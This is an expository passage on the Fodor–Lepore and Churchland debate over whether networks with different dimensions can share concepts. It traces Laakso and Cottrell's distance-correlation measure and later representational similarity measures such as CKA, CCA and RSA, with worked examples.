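Even if Prinz is right about empiricism, the escape may not work. By Fodor and Lepore's standard, two people share a space if their sense organs are identical in every detail, and nobody's are. People have different numbers of receptor cells, and some colour-blind people lack one of the three types of cone in the eye. A looser standard, such as having the same kinds of receptors, would let most people share a space. But it would require saying how alike two sense organs must be, which is the original problem applied to organs instead of concepts. According to Fonseca, Churchland conceded in 1998 that his theory might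 have contained a hidden Humean empiricism, and that such sensory differences between people would ruin it.

### Churchland's replies of 1993 and 1996

Churchland first replied in 1993 in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, and Fodor and Lepore answered him in the same volume. A 1996 collection edited by McCauley, *The Churchlands and Their Critics*, included both pieces and a second reply from Churchland. In these years he still held what Shea calls the microfeatural view, on which each hidden unit stands for some small property of the input, whether or not we have a word for it.

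The second reply makes two main points. One is that a trained network's dimensions are nothing like "is red" or "has a wide nose". Churchland's example is a face-recognition network by Garrison Cottrell and colleagues, with about 4,096 input units, 80 hidden units and 8 output units. The hidden units he illustrates don't respond to any particular part of a face, but together the 80 units let the network tell faces apart with nearly perfect accuracy. He argues that this kind of distributed coding is standard in neural networks.

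Fonseca thinks that this defeats Fodor and Lepore's questions, because they assume that each dimension has a content that we could put into words. He compares two dictionaries. Tearing a page out of an ordinary one removes whole entries, but tearing a page out of an imaginary one that spreads every entry over all its pages would remove only a little of each. It makes no sense to ask which word a page of the imaginary dictionary defines, and he argues that it likewise makes no sense to ask what a single hidden unit means.

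This seems right about the units, but it creates a problem for Churchland's original account, which compared people's concepts by their positions on shared dimensions. If the 80 dimensions of one network have no separate contents, nobody can match them by content with the 80 dimensions of another, so Churchland needed another way to determine when the two networks represent a face in similar ways.

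Shea has a different reply to the claim that dimensions must match. He agrees that there are semantic dimensions, but identifies them with clusters of points in activation space instead of with units. Networks with different numbers of hidden units can group their inputs into the same clusters, and so have the same semantic dimensions. This reply helps with networks that sort things into a few clear categories, but it is less clear how it applies to a network whose points form no clusters.

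Churchland also argued in 1996 that Fodor and Lepore had the wrong subject. They wanted a theory of meaning for sentences and sentence-like thoughts, while he was describing a kind of cognition found throughout the animal kingdom, with human language as a late and perhaps unimportant addition. He wrote that connectionism is not an attempt to solve their problem about language. Fonseca considers this Churchland's best defence, but complains that he didn't stick to it and kept arguing as if his theory could also do what Fodor and Lepore wanted. The defence also limits the theory, because if it isn't about beliefs and the concepts in them, we can't use it to determine whether Joan and John share any.

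Fonseca doubts that the theory accounts for concepts at all. The hidden state of a simple network is a reaction to the current input, while someone who has the concept of a dog can think about dogs when none are around. This objection is fair for the networks that Churchland usually discussed, which pass activity in one direction only, but it doesn't apply to recurrent networks, which carry activity over from one step to the next.

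### Whether similarity could do the work of identity

In their 1999 paper, Fodor and Lepore argue that even if Churchland had a perfectly good measure of content similarity, he couldn't use it in place of identity. They name four jobs for a theory of meaning and claim that a theory based on similarity fails at each. This part of their case doesn't need Quine's conclusion, because they grant for the sake of argument that a theory based on identity would do all four jobs if it had a criterion for when contents are identical.

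One job of a theory of meaning is to say when sentences are true. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. A theory based on similarity would presumably connect "is dead" with properties similar to being dead, such as being in a coma on one's deathbed. But a man in a coma is not dead, so the theory gets the truth conditions wrong. Unlike expressions with the same meaning, expressions with similar meanings often apply to different things. It doesn't help to say instead that "Nixon is dead" is roughly true if Nixon is in a state similar to death, because dogs are similar to cats and it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats.

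This argument works against a theory that uses similarity for everything, but Fodor and Lepore admit in a footnote that they know of no such theory. The proposals they have seen either keep the ordinary idea of what a word applies to or don't discuss it. A defender of similarity can therefore say that "dead" applies to exactly the dead things for both Joan and John, and use similarity only to compare how they think about death. Something other than similarity then has to determine what the word applies to, as in the two-factor theories Block mentions.

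Another job is to explain compositionality, the way the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its words. For example, whatever is part of the meaning of "brown" is also part of the meaning of "brown dog". Fodor and Lepore use the chain from cats to leopards to explosions to show that this principle fails when "is part of" is replaced with "is similar to part of".

Defenders of similarity need only the weaker claim that if John's words are close in meaning to Joan's, his sentences are too. Whether this is true depends on how meanings combine. Suppose the position of a phrase is the average of the positions of its words. If each of John's words lies within 0.1 of Joan's, his phrase also lies within 0.1 of hers, however long it is. If the position is the sum, the differences can add up, and two ten-word phrases can be up to 1.0 apart. Neither rule is good enough for a language, because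 both give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same meaning. Fodor and Lepore are therefore right that nobody had shown that similarity is preserved when people build complex thoughts from simple ones, but they didn't show that this is impossible.

Their argument about translation depends on the same point. A language has infinitely many sentences, so a translator can't learn them one at a time and must work from a finite vocabulary and rules for combining its words. A method that preserves only similarity will be good enough unless small differences between words can grow into large differences between sentences, in which case it will sometimes produce bad translations.

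The last job is to explain people's actions by their desires and beliefs. Fodor and Lepore use a familiar pattern, in which someone who wants a result, and believes it won't happen without a certain action, tries to perform that action. The person must want exactly the result that the belief is about. The respect in which two things are similar can determine what a person does. Zircons look a lot like diamonds, but a woman who wants a diamond won't do what she believes will get her a zircon. They also observe that a landscape with a hungry tiger in it can look very similar to one without, and that telling such cases apart is a large part of what minds are for.

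In the diamond case, however, the desire and the belief belong to one person, so Churchland can allow that both involve the same state with exactly the same content. The pattern then applies to Joan and to John separately, whether or not they have the same concept of a diamond. Having identical contents across people matters only for generalizations that mention a particular content, such as the one about thirst and water. For those, similarity might be enough if we specify the respect in which the contents must be similar. People who agree on what water looks like, and that they can drink it, will treat a glass of it in the same way, even if one of them thinks that water is an element. Fodor and Lepore are right to insist that someone has to specify the respect, and a single overall similarity score doesn't do that.

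Other defenders of holism rely more on the difference between principle and practice. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, accepts that holism has, in principle, the problems that Fodor and Lepore describe, but argues that it avoids them in practice. Shea agrees with Fodor and Lepore that it would make no sense to call two contents similar if there were no such thing as identical contents. But he thinks a holist can say what identity would be, add that real people never achieve it, and use similarity to explain what people do. This answers the charge that similarity without identity is incoherent, but it doesn't provide a way to compare two people when one of them has never heard of Guadalajara.

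### Shared beliefs about George Washington

Fodor repeated the charge of circularity in his 1998 book *Concepts*, in a passage that Goldstone and Rogosky quote. He imagines two people who share some beliefs about George Washington and disagree about others. The natural explanation for why their concepts of Washington are similar is that their beliefs overlap. If Joan has ten beliefs about him and John has eight, and they share six, then they have twelve different beliefs between them. We might score the similarity of their concepts as six out of twelve, or 0.5, or give the more important beliefs more weight.

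Fodor asks whether the six shared beliefs are literally the same or only similar. If they are the same, then two people can have beliefs with identical contents after all, and the explanation of similarity depends on identity. If they are only similar, we still have to explain what makes beliefs similar, which the overlap was supposed to do. For example, Joan and John both believe that Washington was the first president, but Joan may know much more than John about what presidents do. To score how similar their two beliefs are, we would have to count their shared beliefs about presidents, and then ask whether those are the same or only similar.

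Philosophers who accept the analytic/synthetic distinction can avoid the dilemma by saying that some beliefs are literally shared and explaining similarity in terms of them. Atomists such as Fodor himself can do the same. The dilemma is a serious problem for holists who have given up the idea that different people share identical contents, if they explain similarity as overlap. Fodor thought that every account he had heard of did so.

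Two networks' spaces can have similar geometry without having any elements in common. The two toy networks with three and four hidden units had no matching units, but the distances between the points for their pictures were the same. We can compare such distances without first finding a belief, feature or dimension that the networks share. We do need to know which points correspond, and we know this because both networks saw the same pictures. It is much easier to establish that the pictures are the same than that the contents are, and Goldstone and Rogosky try to match the points without relying even on shared pictures. Churchland took this geometric approach in 1998. He gave up the idea that a point gets its content from its position along the axes, and made its content depend on its distances from the other points in the same space and its causal connections to the world.

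## Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks and the reply they drew

The measure that Churchland adopted in 1998 came from Aarre Laakso, a philosopher, and Garrison Cottrell, the computer scientist whose face-recognition network Churchland had already used as an example. Laakso and Cottrell accept that state-space semantics is holistic, but they argue that we can still tell whether two networks represent things alike. They propose that a state in one network represents the same thing as a state in another if each has the same distances from the other states in its own network, whatever the axes stand for and however many there are.

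### Correlating two lists of distances

The method needs a set of inputs that both networks can process. For each network, we record the hidden state that each input produces and calculate the Euclidean distance between every pair of states. With m inputs there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so each network gives a list of that length. The score is the correlation between the two lists:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

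Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the distances between the i-th pair of states in the first and second networks, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over all pairs. The score is 1 if the distances rise together along a straight line, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if the pairs that are far apart in one network are correspondingly close in the other.

Laakso and Cottrell's longer paper, published in 2000, includes a small example that Calvo Garzon reproduces. A network with one hidden unit represents three things, A, B and C, as 0, 50 and 100. A network with two hidden units represents them as (0, 0), (30, 30) and (80, 0). The distances A–B, A–C and B–C are 50, 100 and 50 in the first network and about 42, 80 and 58 in the second. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.91.

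An invariance of a measure is a change to a representation that leaves the score the same. Moving all the points together, rotating them or reflecting them doesn't change the distances between them, so it doesn't change the score. Multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the correlation. Adding the same amount to every distance doesn't change it either, so two arrangements can get a perfect score without having the same shape.

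Another example shows what the score mostly depends on. Suppose a and b are shades of red, and c and d are shades of blue. Network X has two hidden units and places them at a(0, 0), b(0, 1), c(4, 0) and d(4, 1). Network Y has three hidden units and places them at a(0, 0, 0), b(1, 0, 0), c(0, 3, 4) and d(1, 3, 4).

| Network | a–b | c–d | a–c | b–d | a–d | b–c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4.12 | 4.12 |
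| Y | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| Y with a and b swapped | 1 | 1 | 5.10 | 5.10 | 5 | 5 |

The correlation between X and Y is 1.000 to three decimal places. If we swap the two reds in Y, each red is closest to the wrong blue, but the correlation only falls to 0.998. The correlation for the four long distances alone goes from 1 to −1. The overall correlation barely changes because nearly all the variation in each list is between the short distances within a colour and the long ones between colours. Two networks can therefore get a very high score by separating the same broad categories, even if they arrange the members of those categories in opposite ways.

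### Two experiments with colours

Laakso and Cottrell used a database of 627 colour samples, with readings of each sample's light at 61 wavelengths. They trained networks to label each sample as red, yellow, green, blue or purple, with one output unit for each label. In the first experiment, all the networks had three hidden units, but each received its input in one of four encodings, which Laakso and Cottrell compare to the sense organs of different species.

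| Encoding | Input units | What the inputs are |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | Twelve of the readings, as decimals between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | 96 | The same readings, as eight-digit binary numbers |
| Gaussian | 60 | The same readings, each as a bump of activity over five units |
| Sequential | 3 | The digits of the sample's place in the database, from 001 to 627 |

Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding, starting from different random weights, and compared the hidden states of every pair of networks. All correlations between networks trained on the same encoding were above 0.87. Those between networks with real, binary and Gaussian inputs were above 0.8, and those involving the sequential networks were somewhat lower. Laakso and Cottrell concluded that individuals with different sense organs can represent the world in similar ways.

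The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because some of the encodings were already alike. Laakso and Cottrell had expected them to differ, but when they applied their measure to the inputs themselves, the real and Gaussian encodings had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary encoding correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the sequential encoding was almost unrelated to the others. It is a strange model of a sense organ, since it represents each colour by its place in a list, which carries no information about light. A network can still learn the labels from it because the database is ordered by colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on.

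The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10 and used only two encodings, the real one, now with all 61 readings, and a variant of the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for each encoding. The hidden states correlated much less with the inputs, at 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the networks had not simply copied their inputs into the hidden layer. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, repeated both experiments with similar results. There is therefore good evidence, at least for this task, that networks of different sizes can arrive at similar geometries.

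However, the correlation between real and sequential networks in the second experiment was only about 0.3. These networks had learned the same labels for the same samples, but their hidden geometries were not much alike. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training is the likely reason, though they did not test this. In the first experiment a network could make up to 10,000 passes through the samples, while in the second it stopped at any point after 500 passes if it had gone 50 passes without improving. If they are right, the likeness between their "species" comes from long training on the same labels, and it is unclear how much of the high scores the labels alone could produce.

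### How much the labels guarantee

As in the sonar network, correct labels only require the states for different colours to lie on different sides of some dividing surfaces, so the distances between them are largely undetermined. But longer training tends to push the states further from these surfaces. Townsend plotted the hidden states of trained colour networks and found most of them near the corners and edges of activation space, with each colour in its own area.

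Such bunching is enough for a high score. In the extreme case, all states with the same label fall on a single point, and any two labels are the same distance apart. Every distance is then either zero or some fixed number, and any two such networks have a correlation of exactly 1, although they share only their grouping of the samples.

We can estimate how much this matters in less extreme cases. Let p be the share of pairs in which both samples have the same label, and suppose that their distance is zero. Let the distances between samples with different labels have an average of D and a standard deviation of s, and suppose that this variation is unrelated in the two networks. Then the formula for the correlation reduces to

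$$r = \frac{p}{p + (s/D)^2}$$

With five equally common labels, p is about 0.2. If s is 15% of D, the correlation is 0.90. Laakso and Cottrell's average of 0.934 is therefore not much higher than two networks could get if they shared only the five labels.

Townsend separated the two possibilities by calculating three scores. The first uses all the states, as Laakso and Cottrell did. The second uses only the average state for each category, which Churchland calls the prototype, and measures whether two networks arrange the categories in the same way. The third compares distances within each category. Townsend applied these scores to colour networks and to networks that had learned to recognise people in two sets of photographs, CAFE (8 pictures each of 10 people) and Yale (11 pictures each of 15 people).

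| Networks | All states | Category averages | Within categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five colours, 2–25 hidden units | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| CAFE faces, 80 hidden units | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Yale faces, 80 hidden units | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| CAFE faces, 5–25 hidden units | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Yale faces, 5–25 hidden units | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The small face networks recognised people accurately and scored fairly high on the original measure, but their arrangements of the people had almost nothing in common. Their overall scores are about what the labels alone would produce. With s again at 15% of D, the formula gives 0.80 for the CAFE pictures and 0.73 for the Yale pictures. Shea, who assigns contents to clusters of states, could still say that these networks share contents. Churchland can't, because for him the content of a state depends on how far it lies from the others.

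The colour networks do much better on the stricter test. Their average states were arranged similarly, and the arrangements also matched the standard colour wheel, with a correlation of 0.89 for five hues and 0.97 in networks that had learned ten. The labels can't explain this, since each hue had its own output unit and nothing in the labels placed red nearer to yellow than to green. The order must come from the light readings, in which neighbouring hues shade into one another. When Townsend trained networks on the same readings to judge lightness or saturation instead of hue, the correlations between networks with different tasks were only 0.07 to 0.57. The shared geometry therefore depends on both the inputs and the task.

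It is less clear why the face networks with 80 hidden units resembled one another more than the small ones did. Townsend suggests that the small networks may have lacked the capacity to encode relations they weren't trained on. Alternatively, a large hidden layer may preserve more of the distances between the photographs, because even random weights roughly preserve distances when there are enough units. In that case the large networks would share the geometry of their inputs, but not necessarily anything they had learned about faces.

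### Churchland's decisive answer

Churchland presented Laakso and Cottrell's results in a 1998 article, "Conceptual Similarity across Sensory and Neural Diversity", and called their work a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. His example uses two imaginary networks that sort faces into four families, the Hatfields, McCoys, Wilsons and Andersons. Straight lines joining the four prototypes in each network form a solid with four corners. The two networks share their concepts of the families if we can turn, move or reflect one solid so that it fits the other.

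He also proposed a formula of his own for how alike two such solids are. For each edge, it divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum, then averages the results over all the edges and subtracts the average from 1:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \text{average}\left[\frac{|AB - A'B'|}{AB + A'B'}\right]$$

Churchland's formula can give very different results from a correlation. Suppose three concepts form a triangle with sides of 4, 5 and 6 in one network, and the corresponding sides are 6, 5 and 4 in the other. The closest pair of concepts in the first network is the most distant pair in the second, so the correlation is −1, but Churchland's formula gives 0.87 because the lengths don't differ much. Townsend applied the formula to the small face networks and got 0.94 and 0.93 for the category averages, where the correlation was 0.07. Churchland's measure is therefore the worse guide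 to whether two networks arrange their concepts alike, and whether we call two networks similar can depend on the formula we choose. Neuroscientists have since developed a method closely related to Laakso and Cottrell's, called representational similarity analysis, for comparing brains.

Churchland wanted to extend the result from single words to sentences. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time, so its hidden state traces a path through activation space. In 1998 he proposed that two networks have the same concepts if some rotation, movement or reflection makes all their corresponding paths coincide, and he described this as a criterion for accurate translation between individuals. The extension to sentences was a conjecture, because Laakso and Cottrell had tested only networks that assigned each colour one of five labels.

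### Brain states or contents

Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that Laakso and Cottrell had answered the wrong question. Fodor and Lepore had asked about semantic dimensions, and how people with different beliefs could have similar concepts. They thought the colour networks addressed only how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar brain states, a question they compared to how jets and diesels can both be engines. Churchland had praised Laakso and Cottrell's measure for working despite differences in wiring, senses and "neural dimensionality".

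Churchland would need an argument that brain states in corresponding positions also have similar contents. Fodor and Lepore point out that materialism doesn't provide one. A materialist can hold that two brain states of exactly the same kind must have the same content without having any view about states that merely occupy corresponding positions in brains of different sizes.

Laakso and Cottrell's argument assumes Churchland's theory. If distances between states determine their contents, then matching distances mean matching contents. This is a fair reply to the 1992 objection, which was about what would follow if state-space semantics were true, but it gives us no reason to think the theory is true. The sonar network and the birdwatcher's network would have a correlation of 1, although they represent different things. Churchland can explain the difference by what causes the states, but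 the correlation measures only the geometric part of his theory.

The measure also helps with Nebraska and Guadalajara, because we can compare how far Nebraska lies from Kansas, Texas and other places in each person's space without deciding what to do about the extra dimension. We have to leave out Guadalajara, since one person has no state for it, and the score depends on which other places we include. But choosing places is easier than choosing dimensions, because we can at least check how much the score changes with the choice.

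Fodor and Lepore's main new example is the concept of a rock. One person has only three semantic dimensions: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. Another person places rocks at the same position on those three dimensions, but also has a dimension for being animate and thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. This second person could also have a dimension for being abstract, and place rocks near the numbers on it. It would be odd to say that the two people have similar concepts of a rock just because they agree on the first three dimensions.

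This is right, but Laakso and Cottrell's method doesn't give that result. Suppose that on the three shared dimensions, both people place rocks 0.2 from bricks, and turtles 0.9 from both. The second person also has an animacy dimension, with rocks at 0.9, turtles at 0.8 and bricks at 0. When animacy is included, the second person's rocks are 0.92 from bricks and 0.91 from turtles, and bricks are 1.20 from turtles. The correlation between the two people's distances falls from 1 to 0.46.

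Churchland wrote that if two spaces of different dimensions contain solids of the same shape, the solids lie in flat regions with the same number of dimensions, so we can compare them. The four points of network Y, for example, lie on a flat rectangle inside a three-dimensional space, and we can compare this rectangle directly with the one in network X. Fodor and Lepore instead read him as saying that if one space is contained in another, the states of the smaller space are among those of the larger. But the second person's rocks, bricks and turtles form a triangle of a different shape from the first person's, so Churchland need not count their concepts as the same.

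A weaker version of the objection still holds. If the two people disagree only about rocks and share thousands of other concepts, the correlation over all their concepts will hardly change, just as it hardly changed when we swapped the two reds. A high overall score therefore doesn't show that any particular concept matches. To find out whether their concepts of a rock are alike, we would have to compare only the distances from rocks to everything else.

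Fodor and Lepore also argue that the comparison fails even for brain states. Suppose a certain pattern of activity in a small group of neurons causes an animal to flee. We could put the same neurons, with the same connections among themselves, into a larger brain. The same pattern might then cause something else, or nothing at all, depending on which other neurons the group connects to. If what a brain state does determines its kind, then adding dimensions can change its kind without changing its position on the original dimensions.

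This is the strongest of their new arguments, as a list of distances among hidden states leaves out what the rest of the network does with those states. The colour experiments couldn't reveal the problem because every network had the same five outputs and used its hidden states for the same purpose. Churchland could say that a state's content depends on its effects as well as its causes and its distances from other states, but then geometry would be only one of three things that determine content.

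### Different experiences and rival translations

Another part of the original dispute concerned collateral information, Fodor and Lepore's term for what a person picks up from their own experience. Much of what anyone knows about dogs is of this kind, and it could put the dog concept in a different place for each person. Calvo Garzon argues that the colour experiments don't address this problem, because the networks differed in encoding and size but had all learned from the same samples. Cottrell told him that the experiments were never meant to.

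Calvo Garzon illustrates the problem with a small network that learns to add two numbers, each between 0.0 and 0.5 in steps of 0.1, which gives 36 possible pairs. A network can learn to add all of them from five examples if the sums are spread evenly from 0 to 1. It needs more examples if the sums are unevenly spread, as in a set of 14 pairs of which 12 have sums between 0.2 and 0.4. He compares a network trained on the even set to a dog breeder, and one trained on the uneven set to someone who has met few dogs but has eventually learned to recognise them equally well. He predicts that the two networks would arrange their hidden states differently, with a low correlation between the arrangements, even though they compute the same sums.

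He made this prediction in his 1999 thesis without an experiment to support it, and it isn't obviously right. Laakso and Cottrell's method requires two networks to process the same inputs only when we compare them, so we could train one network on each set and then test both on all 36 pairs. The similarity might depend on how lopsided the examples were or how long training lasted.

Townsend's colour networks provide some evidence. One group learned five hues from 627 samples with 61 readings each. Another learned ten hues from 1,269 samples with 421 readings each, including counterparts of the original 627. On the shared samples, the average correlation between the groups was 0.90 for all states, 0.90 for the category averages and 0.65 within categories. The corresponding averages among networks in the first group were 0.90, 0.92 and 0.66, so the extra experience made little difference. Townsend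 also points out that category averages can be compared even if two networks have no samples in common, which answers Calvo Garzon's later complaint that the method works only for identical inputs. But both sets of samples covered the range of colours evenly, so the comparison is more like one between two dog breeders than one between a breeder and someone who has met few dogs.

Calvo Garzon's other objection is to Churchland's claim about translation. He adapts Quine's example of a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The natural translation is "rabbit", but "99% undetached rabbit part", meaning nearly all of a rabbit, still attached to the rest, fits the same occasions. Calvo Garzon imagines a recurrent network that learns the unknown language, another that learns ordinary English, and a third that learns an English in which people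 always speak of such parts of rabbits and cats instead of whole ones. "White" is related to the words for rabbits and cats in the same way in all three, so he predicts that the paths of both English networks will fit those of the first equally well. Causes don't settle which translation is right either, since anyone who sees a rabbit also sees 99% of one.

Churchland replied to Calvo Garzon that the odd English would need extra words for fractions and parts, which would add bends to the paths. Calvo Garzon answered that ordinary English has these words too, so the two networks would have the same vocabulary. This doesn't fully answer Churchland, because the two networks would still use sentences of different lengths to describe the same scene. But good translations often replace a short sentence with a long one, so a difference in length can't show that a translation is wrong. Calvo Garzon's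 objection doesn't apply only to Churchland, since any theory that relies on causes and internal relations has to explain why "gavagai" means a whole rabbit, but it does count against Churchland's claim that matching paths would be enough to identify the correct translation.

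## Later measures of representational similarity and what each counts as the same

Laakso and Cottrell compared networks with one formula. Researchers now have well over thirty, according to Alex Williams's essay in The Transmitter, and these can give conflicting results for the same pair of networks. Each formula depends on a decision about which differences to ignore. For example, if one network's states are a rotated copy of another's, the two representations are the same when only the distances between states matter, but not when each unit has its own meaning.

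In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) make explicit the choice of what counts as the same. They call two representations equivalent if some transformation from a chosen group, such as the rotations, turns one into the other. A good measure is invariant to exactly those transformations. The right group depends on the case. For example, ignoring rotations makes no sense if the space was built with meaningful axes, such as one running from "dark" to "bright".

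### The formulas

All the measures below compare two networks that have processed the same n inputs. Let X be the table of the first network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the corresponding table for the second network. Most of the measures first centre each table by subtracting each unit's average over the inputs from its activations.

The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008, in a paper that cites Laakso and Cottrell. Like their method, RSA correlates two lists of distances, but it leaves open which distance d and which kind of correlation to use:

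$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \text{corr}\big(d(x_i,x_j),\ d(y_i,y_j)\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j$$

Laakso and Cottrell's version, which uses Euclidean distance and ordinary correlation, is invariant to shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. Kriegeskorte and colleagues measured the distance between two activity patterns as 1 minus their correlation, and compared the lists of distances by rank correlation, which uses only their order from shortest to longest. Their version is not invariant to rotation, because the correlation between two patterns depends on each pattern's average over the units, which a rotation changes.

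Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the first network's units and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then looks for another such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller network, with p units, has no directions left. The score is the average of these correlations:

$$\text{CCA}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i$$

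CCA is invariant to every invertible linear transformation, which is any combination of rotating, stretching and slanting that a matrix can undo. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) added a first step to remove noise, which keeps only enough of each network's principal components, the directions along which its states vary most, to cover a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%. They described the result as invariant to affine transformations, which are invertible linear transformations plus shifts. This is true only if the first step keeps the same directions after the transformation, and stretching an axis can change which ones it keeps.

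Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which has become the standard measure in machine learning. For a centred table X, the matrix XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of states, found by multiplying their activations unit by unit and adding. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two networks' matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

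$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^T,\ YY^T\rangle}{|XX^T|\,|YY^T|}$$

CKA has the same invariances as the Euclidean version of RSA. Williams points out that RSA and CKA are formally equivalent once RSA includes a centring step.

Procrustes distance comes closest to Churchland's picture of turning one solid until it fits another. It finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings the two sets of states closest together, and measures the remaining difference:

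$$\text{Procrustes}(X,Y) = \min_Q |XQ - Y|$$

The vertical bars stand for the norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If one network has fewer units, we can add columns of zeros to its table. The distance depends on overall scale unless we first scale both tables to the same norm.

Nearest-neighbour overlap uses even less of the geometry. For each input, we list the k inputs whose states lie closest to its own in each network, and find what share of the neighbours appear on both lists:

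$$\text{overlap}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

A common variant, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs on the two lists combined. If five of ten neighbours match, the first version gives 0.5 and Jaccard similarity gives 5/15, or 0.33. Both are invariant to any change that preserves each input's closest neighbours, including rotation and uniform scaling, even if the change rearranges the distant ones.

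### Four points, rotated and stretched

Suppose a network with two hidden units represents four inputs as a(2, 1), b(2, −1), c(−2, 1) and d(−2, −1), the corners of a rectangle. A quarter turn moves them to a(−1, 2), b(1, 2), c(−1, −2) and d(1, −2). If we then multiply the first unit's activation by 4, we get a(−4, 2), b(4, 2), c(−4, −2) and d(4, −2). The state closest to a was b before this stretch and is c after it.

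| Comparison with the original points | After the rotation | After the rotation and stretch |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA, keeping 75% | 1 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.47 |
| RSA, Euclidean distances, ordinary correlation | 1 | −0.16 |
| RSA, Euclidean distances, rank correlation | 1 | 0.50 |
| Procrustes distance (0 means the same) | 0 | 6 |
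| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 1 | 1 |

The rotation changes none of the scores, but the stretch changes most of them, by very different amounts. For CKA, the inner products of a with a, b, c and d are 5, 3, −3 and −5 at first, and 20, −12, 12 and −20 at the end. The cosine between these two lists is 128/272, or 0.47, and the other three inputs give the same result. For Procrustes, rotating the final points back by a quarter turn leaves each of them 3 away from its starting position, so the distance is the square root of 4 × 9, or 6.

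The settings matter as much as the choice of measure. With a 75% threshold, SVCCA keeps only one direction from each version. In the original, that direction separates a and b from c and d, and in the final version it separates a and c from b and d. The two directions are uncorrelated, so the score falls from 1 to 0. Counting two nearest neighbours instead of one raises the overlap from 0 to 1, because b and c are the two closest states to a in both versions.

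*POUR* (2025) proves that mild uneven stretching changes CKA only slightly. In this example, a stretch of 10% would leave CKA at 0.999.

### When every pair of networks scores 1

Raghu and colleagues had a good reason to want a measure that ignores stretching. The next layer multiplies the activations by a weight matrix, so if we transform the activations by an invertible matrix, we can multiply the weights by its inverse and the layer will produce the same output.

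Kornblith and colleagues proved that this invariance makes a measure useless when there are too few inputs. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and no input's state is a weighted sum of the others, then any measure invariant to all invertible linear transformations gives the same score whatever the states are. This is because a matrix can then send each state to any target independently of the others, so the measure counts every arrangement of states as the same. For example, if a network represents two inputs as (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (2, 5) sends them to (3, 1) and (2, 5), and a matrix with different rows would send them elsewhere.

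Centring reduces the number of units needed for this by one. With three pictures, two units are enough, so every correlation that CCA can find between the toy networks for the cat, dog and truck is 1, even for the two-unit network that placed the cat as far from the dog as from the truck. A layer of four thousand units tested on a thousand pictures would normally get a perfect score against any other layer of that size, even one in an untrained network. Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional networks, a common design for images, have layers with more units than their training set has pictures.

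CCA becomes informative again when inputs outnumber units. If we swap only a and b in the original rectangle, CCA finds one direction with a correlation of 1 and another with a correlation of 0, so its score is 0.5. CKA scores the same swap at 0.94 because it gives more weight to directions in which the states vary more, and the swap changes only the direction with 20% of the variance.

This weighting is an advantage if the directions with the most variance are the important ones. Kornblith and colleagues argue that they are, because training proceeds fastest along them and networks with different random starting weights end up with similar ones. In their experiments, CKA could match the layers of networks that differed in starting weights and width, where earlier measures failed, which is good evidence that CKA picks up something training reliably produces. But a direction with little variance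 can matter a lot to what a network represents. In Fodor and Lepore's example, a landscape with a hungry tiger in it looks much like one without. If few of the test pictures contain tigers, the direction that separates them from the other pictures will have hardly any effect on CKA.

### Networks that rely on different properties

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, built networks that respond to different properties of a picture but get high RSA scores. They trained one network to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and ships. They trained another network of the same design on the same photographs, but with a single pixel changed in each, at a position that depended on the category. The second network learned to rely on this pixel, so it classified the marked photographs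 perfectly but did little better than chance on unmarked ones.

Dujmović and colleagues searched for ten pixel positions whose distances from one another had a rank correlation of over 0.9 with the distances between the categories in the first network. On marked photographs, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks. On unmarked photographs it was low. Choosing positions unrelated to the first network's distances also gave a much lower score than the matched positions did, so the high score did not come merely from both networks sorting the same ten categories.

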